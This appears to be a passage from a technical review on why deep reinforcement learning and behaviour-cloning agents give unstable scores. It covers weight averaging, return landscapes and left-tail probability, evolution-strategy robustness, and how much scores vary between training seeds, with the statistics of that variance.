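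They then tried 278 variations of the training procedure on several tasks. One of the most effective was to average the weights over time. Alongside the current weights θ, the program keeps a second set θ̃ and moves it a small fraction κ of the way towards θ after every update:

θ̃ₜ₊₁ = (1 − κ) · θ̃ₜ + κ · θₜ₊₁

This is an exponential moving average, in which recent weights count most. It does not affect training, because the updates still apply to θ. The table shows how far the average return ranged during the middle half of training on Walker2d, with returns scaled so that the expert's is 1. Each figure is the median of three seeds. One column is for a plain feed-forward network and the other is for a Transformer, the design behind most language models. The Transformer here also received the last 32 states.

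| Training procedure | Feed-forward network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| New expert data at every update | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Dropout of 0.1 (randomly disabling parts of the network) | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Step size reduced much faster | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 16 times as much data per update | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Averaged weights | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Unlimited data did not remove the swings, so a shortage of examples cannot be the main cause. The variations that reduced noise in the updates generally helped. Each standard update uses only 32 randomly chosen recorded steps, so it pushes the weights in a slightly random direction. Block and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop amplifies this noise, an effect they call gradient variance amplification. With three seeds per row, small differences in the table mean little, but the effect of averaging is large for both networks.

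The final score can hide these swings or exaggerate them, depending on how training ends. With the standard procedure, in which the step size shrinks to zero, the weights settled and both networks matched the expert's score by the end of training. When Block and colleagues kept the step size constant and used 500 recorded episodes, the Transformer typically scored 0.93 at its best checkpoint but only 0.60 at its last. The averaged weights scored 0.97 at the end of training.

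### The cliff model

Block and colleagues explain the mismatch between loss and return with a simple model. Let θ be the weights and μ their ideal setting. The training loss is the smooth function ½‖θ − μ‖². The return is −‖θ − μ‖² when θ is within a distance ε of μ, but drops to −C beyond that distance, where C is much larger than ε². The drop represents events such as a robot losing its balance.

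Suppose the ideal weight is 0 and the edge lies 0.1 away on either side. Four successive updates put the weight at 0.15, −0.12, 0.08 and −0.13. The loss never exceeds 0.012, yet three of the four policies are over the edge. The average of the four weights is −0.005, close to ideal.

With a constant step size, the weights never settle on μ because each noisy update moves them away again. Block and colleagues prove that if the step size is large enough relative to ε, the expected return of the latest weights falls short of the best possible by at least C/2. If κ is small enough, the averaged weights fall short by only an amount of order κ. If the step size instead shrinks at the theoretically best rate, the latest weights settle without averaging, and averaging has no advantage in this theory.

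The model has a single step, so the cliff represents everything that happens over an episode. For longer episodes, the researchers construct a separate control problem with no cliff, in which small copying errors can lower the return by an amount that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. They also ran two small simulations, in which training was steady for a linear system that was close to stable, but large swings appeared for a spring when the episode ended if the spring moved past an edge.

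### The same effect in generated text

A language model produces text in a similar loop, since each word it generates becomes part of the input for the next. Block and colleagues trained a model with 270 million weights on short children's stories and saved it after every update in three stretches of training. They gave each saved version the openings of 1,000 stories, cut at four different lengths, and had it always choose the most likely continuation.

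Consecutive checkpoints produced different continuations for 89% of the openings in the early stretch, 77% in the middle stretch and 53% near the end. With averaged weights, the figures were 5%, 2% and 1%. In one example, a boy and his dog find a ball beside a pit. Within about 20 updates, the story changed from a quarrel that the boy's mother settles, to a game that a girl joins, to a rescue by a frog.

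These percentages count any difference in the text, and a different continuation may be just as good. The experiment shows that tiny updates can redirect a long sequence, but the researchers did not systematically grade the stories, so they did not measure any loss of quality.

### Why reinforcement learning may be less sensitive

Behaviour cloning may be especially fragile. Block and colleagues caution that the effect appeared less pronounced in online reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from its own experience. Their only evidence is what they call a small anecdotal exploration, in which even slight changes that broadened the training data seemed to reduce the swings considerably. Their experts' returns were also unstable during training, but not in the same way.

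A plausible reason is that an imitator trains only on states that a competent expert visited, so it has not learned how to recover once it drifts into an unfamiliar posture. An agent that learns by trial and error stumbles often and trains on the resulting data. The Walker2d results therefore show that amplification can be severe, but we should not assume it is equally large for reinforcement-learning agents, whose surroundings must be measured separately.

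### Averaging weights in reinforcement learning

*Improving Stability in Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weight Averaging* (Nikishin, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) had already applied weight averaging to reinforcement learning, giving all the collected weights equal importance. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, an ordinary agent repeatedly reached the maximum score of 200 and then lost the ability to do so, while the agent with averaged weights kept it.

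They also trained agents on six Atari games and four MuJoCo tasks, then continued training with and without averaging. With averaging, the mean score over three runs rose in nine of the ten. It went from 522 to 703 on Breakout and from 1,803 to 2,457 on Walker2d, both large gains compared with the variation between runs. On Hopper it went from 613 to 1,615, but the standard deviations were 683 and 1,143, so that gain is uncertain. The mean fell only on CrazyClimber, from 147,030 to 139,752, a drop that is also within the variation between runs.

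Block and colleagues report that averaging never made an imitator substantially worse, but their results include some small losses. On HalfCheetah, which the imitators never learned to control well, averaging lowered the Transformer's mean return in mid-training from 0.39 to 0.34 of the expert's. The average also has to be updated often enough to keep up with learning. On Walker2d, updating it only once every 100 training steps left it so far behind that the final return was about 0.2.

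Later work has used averaged weights inside the training process, with mixed results. *EMAgnet* (2026) uses them to regularise agents that learn by playing against themselves. In *Echo* (2026), an averaged helper policy supplies the actions from which the algorithm computes its learning targets. Averaging raised the final return by 210 on Hopper and 369 on Ant but lowered it by 687 on Walker. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested averaging in deep learning more generally, on seven combinations of network and dataset, and found that it clearly sped up training but only mildly improved performance on new data.

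Averaging makes successive policies more alike, so an averaged agent's score depends less on exactly when training stops. But averaging does not by itself reduce the consequences of small errors. A policy with a steady score across checkpoints may still respond strongly to a small push or a faulty sensor. The extra training in GIFT reduces this sensitivity.

### Tasks that amplify little

Short episodes leave little time for differences to grow. In the clipped system, the costs for θ = 0.99 and θ = 1.01 are still close after 10 steps. A long game can behave like a series of short ones if it keeps returning to a similar position. In Pong, for example, an agent that makes a mistake loses a point, but the next rally starts afresh.

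Small differences in action also matter less when the dynamics tolerate errors. When Block and colleagues repeated their experiment on other robots, using feed-forward networks, the return in mid-training varied over a range equal to 0.37 of the expert's return on the one-legged Hopper but only 0.15 on the four-legged Ant. A body with several legs on the ground can usually absorb a badly placed step. Small differences matter most in tasks with a sharp boundary between success and failure, such as those where a fall ends the episode.

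The effect of a small difference in action depends as much on the agent's ability to recover as on the physics. A balanced pole is unstable, but a good controller keeps it upright. An agent can also recover without going back to the same sequence of states. If two walkers fall out of step but both keep moving at the right speed, their returns remain similar.

An exponent measures how fast states separate, but the return changes only if the new states earn a different reward, so a high exponent is compatible with a nearly constant return. This may be why the Humanoid gave such different results in different experiments. Young and Pugeault measured some of their highest exponents on humanoid tasks, yet the return of Block and colleagues' Humanoid imitators varied by only 0.03. The two results are not directly comparable, however, because the simulators, rewards and training methods differed.

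## Scores in the neighbourhood of a trained agent's weights

Block and colleagues found that networks trained by imitation could have similar weights even when some walked well and others walked badly, but they suspected that agents trained by reinforcement learning were less fragile. Rahn and colleagues tested such agents by applying many different updates, each separately, to the same trained weights. They then ran each resulting policy and measured the spread of the returns.

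### The return landscape

Rahn and colleagues use deterministic policies in a deterministic simulator and start every episode from the same reference state. This leaves nothing to chance, so each setting of the weights has exactly one return. The return landscape is the function from weights to return:

R(θ) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

Here s₁ is the reference state, T is the episode length, and the policy with weights θ chooses every action. The expected return J(θ), by contrast, averages over start states and all other chance events.

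The next training update reintroduces randomness by replacing the weights θ with u(θ, X), where X is the random batch of experience. The post-update return distribution is the distribution of R(u(θ, X)) over the batches the algorithm might have drawn. A run's final score is a draw from such a distribution, because the last weights come from one random update to the weights before them.

A few disastrous updates may barely affect the mean, so the researchers also define the left-tail probability:

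LTP(θ) = P[ 0 ≤ R(u(θ, X)) < ½ · mode ]

The mode is the most common post-update return. The paper estimates it from a histogram with 100 bins and uses it instead of the mean because failures pull the mean down to a value that may not match any typical policy. Suppose that 920 of 1,000 updates leave a walker with a return of 3,000 and the other 80 leave it with 500. The mean is 2,800 and the left-tail probability is 8%. A second walker that scores 2,800 after every update has the same mean but a left-tail probability of zero.

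### One update applied to 600 policies

The policies came from TD3 and SAC, which learn from a store of past experience, and PPO, which collects new experience for each update. Twenty seeds per algorithm and 10 checkpoints per seed gave 600 policies. Rahn and colleagues applied 1,000 separate updates to each policy and ran each updated policy for one episode of up to 1,000 steps. They mainly used the Brax versions of Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

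Policies with similar mean returns had very different spreads. On Ant, the standard deviation of returns ranged from near zero to more than 1,000 points. The share of updates after which a policy lost at least half of its usual return ranged from almost zero to roughly 10%. At a 10% failure rate, a study with five runs would have a 41% chance that at least one final score was such a failure.

A difference in spread can accompany a difference in behaviour, as in the two Hopper policies trained with SAC, which had similar returns but different gaits. A noticeable share of 10,000 single updates made the policy with the curved gait fail, while the upright policy's returns stayed close to their mean after the updates. When the researchers zoomed in twice on the landscape, the smaller windows looked much like the larger one, so the roughness does not depend on one particular step size.

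To see how the failures happen, the researchers chose 10 TD3 policies per robot with a left-tail probability above zero. For each policy, they compared a successful episode, with a return within 10% of the mean, and a failing one, with a return less than half of the mode. They plotted the two running totals of reward against each other. In nearly every pair, the totals stayed level until the failing policy suddenly stopped collecting reward, so a bad update causes one misstep rather than a generally worse gait. On Walker2d, the robot fell, which ended the episode. HalfCheetah episodes do not end early, so there the robot got stuck in a position that brought little reward, and it sometimes recovered and went on collecting reward at its old rate.

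Rahn and colleagues also trained networks to copy their TD3 policies and measured scores in the neighbourhood of the copies' weights. The average left-tail probability was similar for copies and originals, so by this measure reinforcement-learning agents are about as sensitive as imitators. The correlation between an individual policy's left-tail probability and its copy's was 0.98 on HalfCheetah but only 0.22 on Walker2d, although on both robots the copies' mean returns closely followed the originals'.

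A smaller experiment with PPO on four Atari games also found large changes in return after single updates. The distributions had more varied shapes in these games, and the left-tail probability described some of them poorly.

### Paths between two policies

A program can blend two networks of the same design by mixing their weights:

θ = α · θ₁ + (1 − α) · θ₂, with α between 0 and 1

Rahn and colleagues found that mixing the weights of two policies from the same TD3 run gave a reasonable return all the way along the path from one policy to the other, even when the two were at least 100,000 training steps apart. There is no obvious reason why such a mixture should walk at all. When one policy was in a noisy neighbourhood and the other in a smooth one, the landscape gradually became smoother along the path from the first to the second. When the policies came from different runs, the return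 usually collapsed partway along the path.

For each robot, the test used 500 pairs of weights from the same training run and 500 pairs from different runs. It evaluated 100 mixtures of each pair, with a little random noise added to the weights. A mixture counted as collapsed if its return was below 10% of the worse endpoint's. Almost no mixtures collapsed when both endpoints came from the same run, but far more did when they came from different runs. The four Atari games showed the same contrast.

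The researchers conjecture that each run specialises in one family of behaviours. The result helps to explain why averaging weights along a single run gives a working policy, while averaging them across separate seeds would probably fail. It also suggests that when an agent is unreliable, a steadier policy with a similar return may exist within the same run.

### Whether the roughness is sampling noise

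A smooth function can look rough if each point is estimated from too few samples. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) plots how the average return of a simulated humanoid changes as the weights of an agent in training are moved along its next update and along a random direction. The agent used TRPO, a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update may shift the policy. With the small number of episodes that training algorithms normally use, the surface was so jagged that it was impossible to tell good weights from bad. With many more episodes per point, the same surface was fairly smooth.

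Sampling noise cannot explain the results of Rahn and colleagues, because repeating one of their episodes would give exactly the same return. They also measured a different function from the one the other group measured.

| | Rahn and colleagues | Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Function | R(θ), the return from one start state | J(θ), the expected return |
| Actions | Deterministic | Drawn at random from the policy |
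| Start state | The same in every episode | Varies between episodes |
| Episodes per point | 1, which is exact | From a few to very many |
| Stage of training | 10 checkpoints throughout each run | After about 300,000 steps, in the plot that varies the number of episodes |

Both results can be true of the same agent. For example, a walker might fall from 5% of start states, with each update changing which ones. Its return from a single start state might jump between 3,000 and 500 as the weights change, while its average over all start states would stay at 2,875. The lower tail would also appear in ordinary test episodes of one fixed policy, provided the tests covered enough start states.

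Alternatively, a bad update could make the walker fall from most start states, which would lower J(θ) too. Rahn and colleagues also found long lower tails in the returns from other start states, but they analysed each state separately, so their results do not show whether the same updates fail from all of them. Block and colleagues trained agents by imitation and found that their scores swung widely even when averaged over 20 start states, which suggests that some updates lower the score from many start states.

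Random actions can also smooth the landscape. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, found this for simulated robots, though only in some environments. They also studied a 5 × 5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another, where they could compute the objective exactly. About a quarter of training runs still ended at the poorer reward, so some of the difficulty remains even without sampling error. A sharp valley separated the two solutions, and more random policies removed it along the line between them.

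In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) looked for roughness in averaged returns by plotting the returns at weights near those of PPO agents. They did this on 27 standard tasks, using at least 200,000 steps of play for each point. Along random directions, most of the easier tasks had broad, smooth peaks, while Atari games with rare rewards had flat or very noisy surfaces. Along the policy gradient, the direction that should raise the return fastest, the return often held steady or rose for a short distance and then fell sharply. They call these drops cliffs and found them occasionally in almost every task.

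Any peak looks like a cliff on a large enough scale, so Sullivan and colleagues tested whether cliffs affect training. They chose 12 checkpoints where the gradient pointed towards a cliff and 12 where it did not. From each, they took a few training steps with PPO or with A2C, an older algorithm that does not limit changes to the policy. They measured the return over 1,000 episodes before and after these steps, in ten trials per checkpoint, and repeated the test with eight combinations of settings.

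| Algorithm | Average change in return at cliffs | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | −0.3% to −8.5% | −0.3% to +4.4% |
| PPO | −0.2% to +0.1% | −0.4% to +0.4% |

A2C's return fell at the cliffs with all eight combinations and rose elsewhere with seven. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the larger losses, so cliffs exist in the expected return. The average loss of 8.5% is small compared with the halved returns in the Brax experiments, but averaging over trials and checkpoints could hide a few severe failures. PPO avoided the losses, but its return barely changed anywhere, so the test does not show that it can make progress near a cliff.

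These experiments suggest that a final score averaged over many start states varies less between nearby weights than a score from a single start state, but how much less is uncertain. A direct test would apply the same 1,000 updates to a trained policy and average each result over many start states.

### Training towards steadier weights

If steadier policies exist nearby, an algorithm can be designed to move towards them. To do this, Rahn and colleagues test each update before accepting it, using the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, here the lowest 10% of post-update returns. Minimising the left-tail probability alone would not work, because a robot that never moves has no return to lose.

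The lowest 100 returns average 1,000 for the walker whose updates give 3,000 in 920 cases and 500 in 80, and 2,800 for the walker that always scores 2,800. The CVaR therefore separates two policies with the same mean. It is also low for a policy that is reliably bad.

The procedure starts from trained weights θ and repeats four steps:

1. Apply many trial updates to θ, run the resulting policies and compute the CVaR of their returns.
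2. Let TD3 propose an actual update to new weights θ′.
3. Apply trial updates to θ′ and compute the CVaR there.
4. Keep θ′ if its CVaR is at least (1 − δ) times the old one, where δ is a small tolerance. Otherwise, restore the earlier networks and stored experience.

The researchers applied this method to at least 10 policies per robot. After 40 training steps, the method had reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 had. Each decision about one update requires running episodes from many others, which is practical in a fast simulator but hardly on a physical robot.

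Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, propose a cheaper method that needs no trial updates. PPO has a second network, the critic, that predicts the average return from each state. They replace it with a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns, Z(s). They then adjust the advantage Â, PPO's estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected, in one of two ways:

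Â ← Â − w · Kurt(Z(s)) or Â ← Â − w · Skew(Z(s))

Kurtosis is high when extreme outcomes are common. Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution is, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the standard deviation of post-update returns, averaged over 10 seeds, and includes the researchers' own rerun of the rejection method.

| Robot | PPO | Rejecting updates | New critic, no penalty | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
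|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2d | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty cut the spread on Walker2d by 75%, from 799 to 196, with comparable returns. On HalfCheetah it raised the spread by 56%, from 265 to 413, and every other alternative to plain PPO also increased it.

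Jabs and colleagues attribute the difference to how well PPO's ordinary critic tracks the effects of updates. The correlation between variation in its predictions and variation in post-update returns was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, about 0.5 on Ant and Hopper, and 0.20 on Walker2d. In their view, the penalties help where the critic tracks returns poorly. The results fit this explanation, but they cover only four tasks.

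It is also unclear why the penalty helps. As printed, it depends on the state and not on the action. In the basic policy-gradient formula, which Ilyas and colleagues set out, subtracting any fixed function of the state leaves the average update unchanged. The benefit may therefore come from the noise in the updates or from PPO's limit on policy changes. Anyone using the method on a new robot would have to measure the spread before and after applying it.

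### Random changes to the weights

An alternative to testing an agent's own training updates is to add random noise to its weights. Some algorithms already learn this way. An evolution strategy, or ES, creates many randomly altered copies of a network, scores each one, and moves the weights towards the copies that did well. It therefore maximises

E[ J(θ + σε) ]

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight, and σ sets the size of the changes. This is the average score of the neighbourhood, so the algorithm should prefer weights whose neighbours also do well.

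Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, tested this on a simulated humanoid. They compared ES with TRPO and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best networks of each generation and randomly alters them. All three trained the same network of about 167,000 weights to a return of about 6,000. For ten agents per method, they made 1,000 copies of each with randomly changed weights and ran each copy 100 times. Their robustness score is the median return of the altered copies divided by the return of the original, so 0.5 means a typical neighbour does half as well.

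The ES agents were significantly more robust than the others to random changes in their weights, although all the agents had about the same return. This is partly expected, because the test used changes of the size that ES had trained with. The genetic algorithm had trained with changes about nine times smaller, but its agents were less robust than the ES agents even when tested with changes of that size. TRPO agents were more robust than the genetic algorithm's, even though TRPO makes no random changes to the weights.

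Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, published a broader comparison in October 2026. They trained agents on sequences of 20 tasks and measured how far they could alter the weights before an agent failed. Their networks consist of several blocks of weights, and they alter each block θₗ by

θₗ → θₗ + ε · ‖θₗ‖ · ξ / ‖ξ‖

where ξ is a random direction and ε is the size of the change relative to the block. An agent solves a task if it gets at least halfway from an untrained network's return to that of the best method. The neighbourhood width is the ε at which half of 64 altered policies no longer solve the task. The table gives widths as multiples of PPO's.

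| Environment | Evolution strategy | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 34 | 15 |
| Acrobot | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| MountainCar | 2.7 | 0.32 |
| MiniGrid (finding a goal in a room) | 5.6 | 2.3 |

Over all 13 settings in these environments, the median width for ES was 3.9 times PPO's. For C-CHAIN, the method that reduces churn, it was 1.4 times PPO's. These networks had fewer than 8,000 weights. The ES advantage disappeared on Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles for which the agents used more than a million weights. After random changes of the size used in ES training, 6% of the altered ES policies and 7% of the altered PPO policies failed a level they had solved before the change.

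Random directions might be an unfair test of PPO, which moves along gradients. Nisioti and colleagues therefore also moved each agent's weights along the path they took while the agent learned the next task. PPO's neighbourhood was as narrow along that path as in random directions, with a median ratio of 1.00. Sullivan and colleagues, by contrast, found that returns often drop much faster along the gradient than in random directions. However, they used the gradient at a single moment and scaled their random directions differently, while the path here covers the training on a whole task.

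An agent whose nearby weights also score well can have a lower score than other agents. On HalfCheetah, the reinforcement-learning methods reached higher returns than evolution strategies (ES), even when the task did not change. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that gradient steps can climb narrow peaks that ES smooths over.

### What the neighbourhood means for frozen weights

Rahn and colleagues argue that the distribution of returns for weights near θ represents an agent's performance better than the return at θ itself. They reason that the weights keep changing during training, and that a good agent should tolerate tiny changes to them.

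One objection is that nearby policies do not matter once the weights are frozen and the agent performs well in thorough tests.

One of Lehman and colleagues' artificial landscapes is shaped like a doughnut, with high scores in a ring and a score of zero in the hole. With large enough random changes, ES settles in the middle of the hole, because most of the altered copies land on the ring and score highly. The policy at the centre still scores zero. Neighbouring scores can therefore supplement an agent's own score but cannot replace it.

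Rahn and colleagues' argument is stronger when the weights will change again. For an agent that keeps learning after its test, the left-tail probability estimates the risk from the next update. The distribution also helps in judging an algorithm, since it shows what the run might have scored with a different last batch. Even frozen weights may change slightly if an engineer rounds them to save memory. Lehman and colleagues suggest that robust networks would need less numerical precision, but they did not test this.

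An agent that tolerates changes to its weights may also tolerate changes in its surroundings, such as a slippery floor or a faulty sensor. Lehman and colleagues call this idea interesting speculation and leave it for later work. Rahn and colleagues suggest that noisy neighbourhoods could cause problems when a policy moves from a simulator to a real robot.

For one kind of fault, the link is exact. Suppose a sensor adds a constant error c to the observation x. The first layer of the network multiplies its input by weights W and adds a bias b, so it now computes

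W(x + c) + b = Wx + (b + Wc)

The faulty sensor has the same effect as changing the bias, one of the network's weights, by Wc. Nisioti and colleagues use this equivalence in part of their analysis. But this change is in one specific direction, and an agent that withstands most random changes to its weights may still fail in that direction. A change in friction has no such simple equivalent in the weights.

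Experiments by Nisioti and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Between tasks, the researchers shifted the observations, changed physical properties such as gravity or pole length, or reversed the actions. They measured each agent's return on the next task before the agent had trained on that task again. ES had the highest return in 10 of 14 settings and was significantly better than every reinforcement-learning method in 8. The researchers also measured the share of randomly altered policies that could solve both the current task and the next. This share correlated strongly (0.77) with how well a method learned new tasks without forgetting old ones.

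This evidence fits the conjecture but does not establish it. ES and PPO differ in many ways besides the width of their neighbourhoods. The agent had also seen many of the "next" tasks before, so a high return could reflect memory as much as tolerance of new conditions. On Kinetix, where every level was new, no method did well on the next level without training on it. A better test would run two policies from the same algorithm, with equal returns but different left-tail probabilities, such as the two hoppers, under the same altered friction or sensor error.

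## How much scores vary between training seeds

A single update moves an agent's weights only slightly, yet it can halve the return of some policies. Retraining the agent with a different seed changes far more, because every random choice in the run can come out differently. Depending on the algorithm and the task, the effect on the final score ranges from almost nothing to the difference between a working agent and a useless one.

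### What a seed changes

Random numbers determine the initial weights and the choice of stored experiences, and usually also the agent's exploratory actions and the starting states of many tasks. These numbers come from several generators in different parts of the software. The sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the seed separately for Python, the numerical library NumPy and the machine-learning library PyTorch.

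The seed determines less when training starts from an existing network. *WinDOM* (2026) describes a model that learns to find items on a computer screen. Its three runs started from identical weights, and the seed determined which 8,000 training examples were used, their order and the answers the model tried. Final accuracy differed by at most 0.9 percentage points between runs.

Unlike a supervised learner, a reinforcement-learning agent collects its own training data, so an early difference in its choices changes what it can learn later. *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) studied a task in which an underpowered car has to gain momentum on one slope to reach the top of the opposite hill. Reaching the top earns 100 points, and each acceleration incurs a small penalty. If the car happens to reach the top early, the agent learns to drive there. Otherwise it collects only penalties and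 learns to stop accelerating, which makes success even less likely. With DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, and ordinary random exploration, the car reached the top within 50,000 steps in 22% of 1,000 trials.

This feedback can enlarge differences between seeds, but the differences also occur without it. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) measured the variance between seeds for agents that learn from a fixed dataset and described it as small. The average variances, 0.0025 to 0.0043 depending on the task, correspond to standard deviations of about 5 to 7 percentage points in the success rate. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three supervised training runs of one language model that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

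### Runs that share a seed

With enough care, repeating a run with the same seed reproduces it exactly. *GzDRL* (2026) reports that five runs of a simulated hovering task with the same seed had identical weights at every checkpoint. Five runs with different seeds had an average return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7% of the average.

Many training set-ups are not exactly repeatable, because computers round numbers. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many units and can add the parts in a different order each time. With rounding to three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) isolated this effect by fixing everything else, including the initial network and the exploratory actions. The agents had identical experiences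 for tens of thousands of steps before the rounding errors compounded and the results diverged. With fully deterministic training, five learning curves were identical.

*A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) lists two further causes: different GPU models may round differently, and a software library may use a random generator that the experimenter's seed does not control. PyTorch has a deterministic mode, but according to the textbook, it can slow training and may not cover every operation.

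Repeating a run on the same training file can change the score much less than using a new seed. *LODESTAR* (2026) trained part of a question-answering system with three seeds, which changed the grouping and order of the training questions. The scores were 0.5343, 0.5283 and 0.5390, with a standard deviation of 0.0054. A repeat of the first run on the same training file scored 0.5333, a change of 0.0010. One repeat is too few to show how much scores usually vary when the training file stays the same.

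Fixing the seed lets a researcher replay the same run, which helps find errors in code, but it doesn't make that run typical of the algorithm.

### Two groups of five identical runs

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, tested whether random seeds alone could make an algorithm look significantly better or worse. They had noticed that some public code included a search for the best seed. They trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with the same settings, randomly split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves were clearly different. A t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with its standard error, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. On Hopper the difference was not significant (t = 2.22, p = 0.18).

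Henderson and colleagues made the HalfCheetah comparison widely known. Their paper shares two lead authors with the earlier one and gives the same t and p values to four decimal places, so the two papers almost certainly report one result rather than two independent ones.

The p-value depends on what the test counted as one observation. If the test had compared ten final scores, one per run, a t of −9.09 would have given a p of about 0.00002. Both papers instead describe averaging t-tests over the whole of training. Islam and colleagues report an average t of −0.13 and a p of 0.23 for another comparison, but a single test with that t would give a p of about 0.9, so they must have run many tests and averaged the t-values and p-values separately. For some other comparisons, they mention tests on "sample rollouts", which are individual episodes. One observation was probably an episode or a point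 on a learning curve, not a training run.

Treating episodes from the same run as independent evidence about the algorithm makes the standard error too small, and an average of p-values is not a p-value. The 0.0016 therefore does not mean that seeds produce such a gap only once in about 600 comparisons. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and the papers show only one of them. The experiment does show that two accurately reported five-run averages of the same algorithm can look like results from different algorithms.

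Henderson and colleagues also report how uncertain such averages are. The table gives the average return for four algorithms, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets. ACKTR is another algorithm that adjusts its policy directly.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) |
| ACKTR | 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131) | 2,546 (1,875 to 3,217) |
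| PPO | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) |
| TRPO | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) |

On HalfCheetah, the intervals for the first three algorithms overlap, so their ranking is uncertain, but TRPO was clearly worst in this comparison. DDPG's interval is about six times as wide as TRPO's.

### Groups of twenty

Colas and colleagues repeated the group comparison with more runs. They trained DDPG 40 times each on HalfCheetah and the hill-climbing car, then compared randomly drawn groups of 20 runs from the same task. They did this 1,000 times with each of two statistical tests and two ways of scoring a run. No comparison showed a significant difference in seven of the eight combinations of task, test and score, and 5.1% did in the eighth.

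They concluded that 20 seeds were enough to deal with the variation, but their experiment measured only false alarms, since every group came from the same algorithm. A valid test at the usual 5% level raises a false alarm in about 5% of independent comparisons, whether the groups contain 5 runs or 20. Rates of exactly zero may mean that the groups overlapped, because all came from the same 40 runs.

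Averages over 20 runs can be imprecise even when false alarms are rare. DDPG's final score on HalfCheetah averaged 3,596, with a standard deviation of 1,102 between runs. The difference between the averages of two independent groups of 20 runs then has a standard error of 1,102 × √(2/20), or about 350 points. Chance alone would often produce gaps of several hundred points. A gap of up to about 680 points, or 19% of the average score, would not be statistically significant, so a comparison could easily miss a real improvement of 10%.

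The results from groups of 5 and groups of 20 are therefore compatible. Averages of five runs can differ widely by chance, but the difference will seldom be statistically significant in a test that counts each run once.

### Separating seeds from episodes

An average score is uncertain for two reasons: the training runs may be unrepresentative, and the test games may have been lucky or unlucky. Suppose a researcher trains n agents and has each play m games. Let σₛ be the standard deviation of the agents' true expected returns, and σₑ the standard deviation of one agent's score from game to game. The standard error of the overall average is

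SE = √( σₛ²/n + σₑ²/(n·m) )

Playing more games per agent shrinks only the second term. With σₛ = 20 and σₑ = 50, five agents playing 100 games each give a standard error of √(400/5 + 2,500/500) = √85, or about 9. One agent playing 500 games, the same total, gives √(400 + 5), or about 20.

| Training runs | Games per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 8.9 |
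| 10 | 50 | 6.7 |

A researcher who trains only one agent cannot detect the variation between training seeds, which is the larger source of error. The agent's 500 scores vary only from game to game, with a standard deviation of 50, so the usual calculation gives a standard error of 50/√500, or 2.2. That is correct for this agent's mean score but about nine times too small for the algorithm's.

Playing too few games per agent causes the opposite mistake. The variance of the agents' measured averages is σₛ² + σₑ²/m, where σₑ²/m is noise from the games. With four games each, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 32, even though the true standard deviation between agents is only 20. To estimate σₛ, the researcher has to subtract σₑ²/m from the measured variance. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) reports an experiment that tested each agent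 on ten episodes, and this noise was small compared with the differences between runs.

Scores can also have the same overall distribution for different reasons. Clary and colleagues found two clusters of Q\*bert scores among ten A2C agents, and individual agents scored in both clusters. Agents trained with two other algorithms did not show this pattern, so the game alone probably does not cause it. On Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the researchers pooled the scores of all ten agents. Choosing a better agent would therefore help on Space Invaders, but a Q\*bert agent trained from another seed would probably still score in both clusters.

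### Runs that fail completely

The standard deviation between seeds is hard to interpret when most runs succeed and a few learn nothing. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran DQN 250 times per setting on several small tasks and found many lopsided or two-peaked score distributions. On Lunar Lander, one setting had a long tail of poor runs that an experiment with three seeds would probably miss. If one run in ten failed, three runs would include no failures 73% of the time.

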